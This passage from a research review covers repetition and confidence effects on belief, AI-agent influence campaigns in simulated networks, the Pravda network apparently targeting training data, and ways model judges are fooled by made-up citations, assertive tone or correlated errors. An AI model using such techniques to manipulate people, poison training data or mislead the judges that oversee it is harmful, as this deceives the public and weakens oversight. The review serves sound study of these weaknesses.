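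The experiment was also about how to describe a shape, a question with no true or false answer. The task rewarded people for matching their partners, so it made sense to go along with the majority. Someone who adopts a popular falsehood on social media doesn't have that reason to conform. The study shows that many similar agents can shift a group's conventions, but not that they can make people believe something false.

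### Is it the number of accounts or the number of messages?

Two simulations help separate the effect of the number of speakers from the effect of the number of messages. Both use language models in place of the public, so neither measures how people would respond.

In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) simulated a small social network with 12 ordinary users. From the second round on, each user saw four ordinary posts and one from an attacker pushing a position. The attacker posted from either one account or four, but the users saw 60 of the attacker's posts in total either way.

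Four accounts were not reliably more persuasive than one. On a scale from −3 to 3, four accounts moved the simulated users about 0.06 points more than one account did with smaller models, and 0.04 points less with larger models. This matches the human experiment with shared headlines, but models simulating people could respond this way for different reasons than people do.

In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) added 80 AI agents to discussions among 200 simulated users, without holding exposure constant. By the end, 35 percent of the simulated users opposed capitalism, compared with 2 percent without the agents. The share opposed to feminism barely changed.

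In a simulated discussion of abortion, 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but 40 did. More agents also wrote more posts, however, and when 80 agents posted only every eighth round, most of their effect disappeared. In a simulated group of 50, a single agent whose posts reached everyone raised the share opposing abortion from 10 to 43 percent. In this simulation too, how often users saw the message seems to have mattered more than how many accounts sent it.

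Extra accounts could still help a real campaign reach each person more often. If one account can show someone a claim once before the person tires of it, four accounts might show it four times. On the curve from the text-message experiment, going from one viewing to four adds about half a point on a six-point scale. The person would become more convinced even if the number of speakers had no effect of its own, and the exposure gap would widen if nobody repeated true claims as often.

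### What have influence operations done so far?

A campaign also has to get people's attention, and this has limited earlier operations. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake Twitter accounts to influence Americans. As Schroeder and colleagues note, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or voting. The agency relied on people to write its posts. AI would have made the posts cheaper to produce, but would not necessarily have brought them a wider audience.

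Persuasive laboratory conversations are also hard to recreate elsewhere. In the contest with debaters, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. Few people will spend that long discussing policy with a stranger's account.

A change of opinion may not lead to action either. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. But the kind of information probably matters. When Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI explain what a donation to Save the Children would achieve, people gave an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence after talking to a professional canvasser.

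In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report no clear evidence, as of October 2026, that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect people to work with AI at first, supplying local knowledge and strategy while AI translates and rewrites messages. They cite one state-backed campaign that published more articles after it started using AI, with no detected loss of credibility among readers in a survey experiment. This is not evidence that the campaign changed anyone's beliefs.

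Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert operations also reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public. The experiments show how such conversations can affect people who take part, but not how many people do so or how often they hear the same claim.

Some operations may target AI training data rather than people. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to read and attract few human visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the network mainly targets the software that collects text for training language models.

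## Do language models used as judges respond to the same cues?

Language models now do much of the judging that people used to do, such as grading answers and comparing chatbots' replies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes how developers use a model's choice between two responses as feedback for training other models. When people supply that feedback, their preference for assertive answers can teach a chatbot to sound too sure. Replacing people with a model solves this problem only if the model doesn't also favor assertive answers.

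### Does repetition make a claim seem truer to a model?

Griffin and colleagues ran the first test, in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, with 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3. GPT-3 keeps no memory between prompts, so the second prompt included the statements it had already rated. For a statement that would otherwise score in the middle of a six-point scale, earlier exposure raised truth ratings by 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. Ratings of interest, sentiment and importance didn't rise. Earlier exposure had no reliable effect in people or GPT-3 when the first task was to rate truth.

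Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák tested four newer models in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*. Each model played a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts, and could comment on, reshare or ignore each post. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers used 100 statements, ten sets of surrounding posts and three runs of each combination, and collected 336,000 ratings.

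In each run, the model rated either truth, importance, interest or sentiment. As in the GPT-3 study, the last three ratings help to show whether an increase is specific to truth. The differences between repeated and new statements were:

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
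| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

The researchers conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings most. But its importance and sentiment ratings also rose a lot, so general familiarity may explain much of the increase. Qwen's importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings, which looks like a mere exposure effect. Repetition had no reliable effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings, and it lowered the model's ratings of how interesting the statements were. Llama rated repeated statements as slightly truer but lower on everything else, which fits neither effect. Llama's small increase in truth ratings is less certain than it looks, because repeated runs gave practically identical ratings and the main analysis seems to have counted each run separately.

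Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings most for statements it had rated implausible. According to the fitted line, repetition adds about 1.6 points to a statement that would otherwise score 2, but only about 0.1 to one that would score 6. Repeating both would shrink the gap between them from 4 points to about 2.5. Part of this may be a statistical artefact, since extreme averages tend to be less extreme when measured again. If the pattern is real, repeating true and false claims equally could make a model like this worse at telling them apart.

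All four models were small, and the researchers say larger ones might behave differently. The surrounding posts also influenced ratings about as much as the statement itself did. So we can't tell from these results whether a frontier model would favour a debater who makes the same claim in every turn.

### Does wording affect what a model believes?

An assertive tone can strongly affect a model's answers. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B wrong advice on questions it otherwise almost always answered correctly. Assertive advice raised its error rate by 16 to 27 percentage points more than hedged advice did. This result comes from only one model, and Ni cites research in which deference to advice varied about 75-fold between models from the same year.

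A judge could reasonably give tone a little weight. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time and their unhedged answers 40 percent. But about three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, a judge would pick the right one only 56 percent of the time if it chose the more confident wording and guessed at random when the two sounded equally sure.

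A model's wording may not match its confidence. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) had nine models reason about multiple-choice questions. They then added "So, the answer is" after the reasoning and measured each model's confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose. All nine models were overconfident.

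The researchers next looked for words and short phrases in the reasoning that predicted this confidence. In one model, "maybe" and "perhaps" went with higher confidence, and "double check" and "subtract" with lower. A person reading the reasoning would probably have taken "maybe" and "perhaps" as signs of lower confidence. The phrases that best predicted this model's confidence had little connection with whether its answers were right.

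To test whether the phrases affected confidence, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid the five phrases that most strongly predicted confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in seven of the nine models. But accuracy fell in four, in one case from 62 to 25 percent, although the abstract describes the method as working without a loss of performance. Telling the models to use the phrases also shrank the gap in five models. So wording predicts a model's confidence, but there is only weak evidence that wording affects confidence.

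### Do current judges prefer a confident or polished mistake?

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave three models pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and made the wrong one look better in various ways. The judges chose the right answer this often:

| How the wrong answer looked better | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording, with the right answer hedged | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
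| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Made-up citations and scholarly language | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

Confident wording rarely swayed the judges. The researchers didn't report how the judges did on the same pairs before the rewriting, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with tone. The questions may also have been easy, because they came from TruthfulQA, a 2022 test of common misconceptions that newer models may know well. A confident tone could matter more when a judge doesn't know the answer.

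Made-up citations worked much better, even though those questions came from TruthfulQA too. When the researchers asked Claude to review its verdicts for bias, its reviews typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still labelled the verdict unbiased. Warning the judge about citations beforehand helped more, raising Claude's accuracy from 79 to 91 percent and Gemma's from 51 to 75 percent.

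Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested newer language models from 2026 as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their verdicts hardly changed when the two answers swapped places, although sensitivity to order is a known weakness of model judges. The researchers also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text. These were more biased than the language models, and several favored an answer when told that most people preferred it. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent. Both answers in that test were correct and the better one was just clearer, so this doesn't show that emotional writing makes a false claim convincing. Decision models are still attractive for large-scale judging because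 they cost 37 times less than the 2026 language models.

Models may also have something like processing fluency. A text's *perplexity* measures how unpredictable it is to a model. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that model judges gave low-perplexity text higher scores than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. The paper suggests that this is why models prefer their own writing.

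Later work casts doubt on that explanation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models still favoured their own answers among the most predictable texts, clearly on one test and barely on another. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the same text got a different score when the label naming its author changed. Predictable text could still get higher scores for other reasons.

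Poor presentation doesn't explain every grading error. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes 72 student solutions that a model had graded badly. After the researchers rewrote them in a standard style without changing the reasoning, the model still made large errors on 89 percent of them.

### Does hearing both sides help a model judge?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposing statements about little-known technologies. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate:

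| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were reliable. The title makes the models look worse than they were, because most started out far more accurate than people and had less room to improve. All except Gemma were still much more accurate than people after the debate. But Gemma's result shows that arguments can make a weak judge much worse, even when it is given both sides. People didn't improve when a single adviser argued for one answer.

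Carro and colleagues didn't vary how confident or polished the debaters sounded, so the experiment can't show whether those cues misled Gemma. To study how model judges respond to one another, they told some judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and others a false one, then let panels discuss the debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was the only one with the correct answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, while a judge who was the only one with a wrong answer switched to the correct one 18 percent of the time.

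Confidence doesn't explain this difference, because lone judges who held the true belief were slightly more confident than those who held the false one. In panels that mixed different models, outnumbered judges moved towards the right answer more often than away from it, but the difference from uniform panels was reliable only for panels of seven. These judges were partly playing a role, so they may have defended an assigned belief differently from one of their own.

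### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

A panel of people and models can catch an error only if some of its members don't make it. Suppose a person and a model are each wrong about 20 percent of claims, and someone checks every claim on which they disagree. An error gets through only when both are wrong, which happens with probability

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is 0.2 and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, 4 percent of claims get through. With a correlation of 0.3 the figure is about 9 percent, and with 0.75 it is 16 percent, so the second judge catches few of the first one's errors.

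Adding another model as a judge may therefore achieve little. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92 percent of the time on a standard set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the researchers' formula, the three models together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models share more of their errors.

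Models' mistakes seem to overlap less with people's mistakes than with each other's. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models tried to spot AI-generated images of legal evidence. The correlation between how two models did on the same images was 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, individual physicians mentioned the correct diagnosis in 30 to 38 percent of the cases where a model had missed it.

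People still need knowledge that the model lacks if they are to correct its errors. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared two groups of physicians with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 cases. Before the physicians had the model's help, only Claude was right on 13 cases, and everyone was wrong on four. Neither group of physicians mostly got right any case that Claude got wrong, so adding their opinions couldn't have corrected any of its errors.

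These studies measured ordinary mistakes, not those caused by repetition or a confident tone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that people and models can have a bias with the same name but make errors on different cases. But it warns that models trained on human writing may absorb the habits that mislead people. Lukassen and colleagues cite research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and model judges. A panel of people and models will probably catch many errors that a panel of models alone would miss, but a convincing fake citation could still mislead every member.
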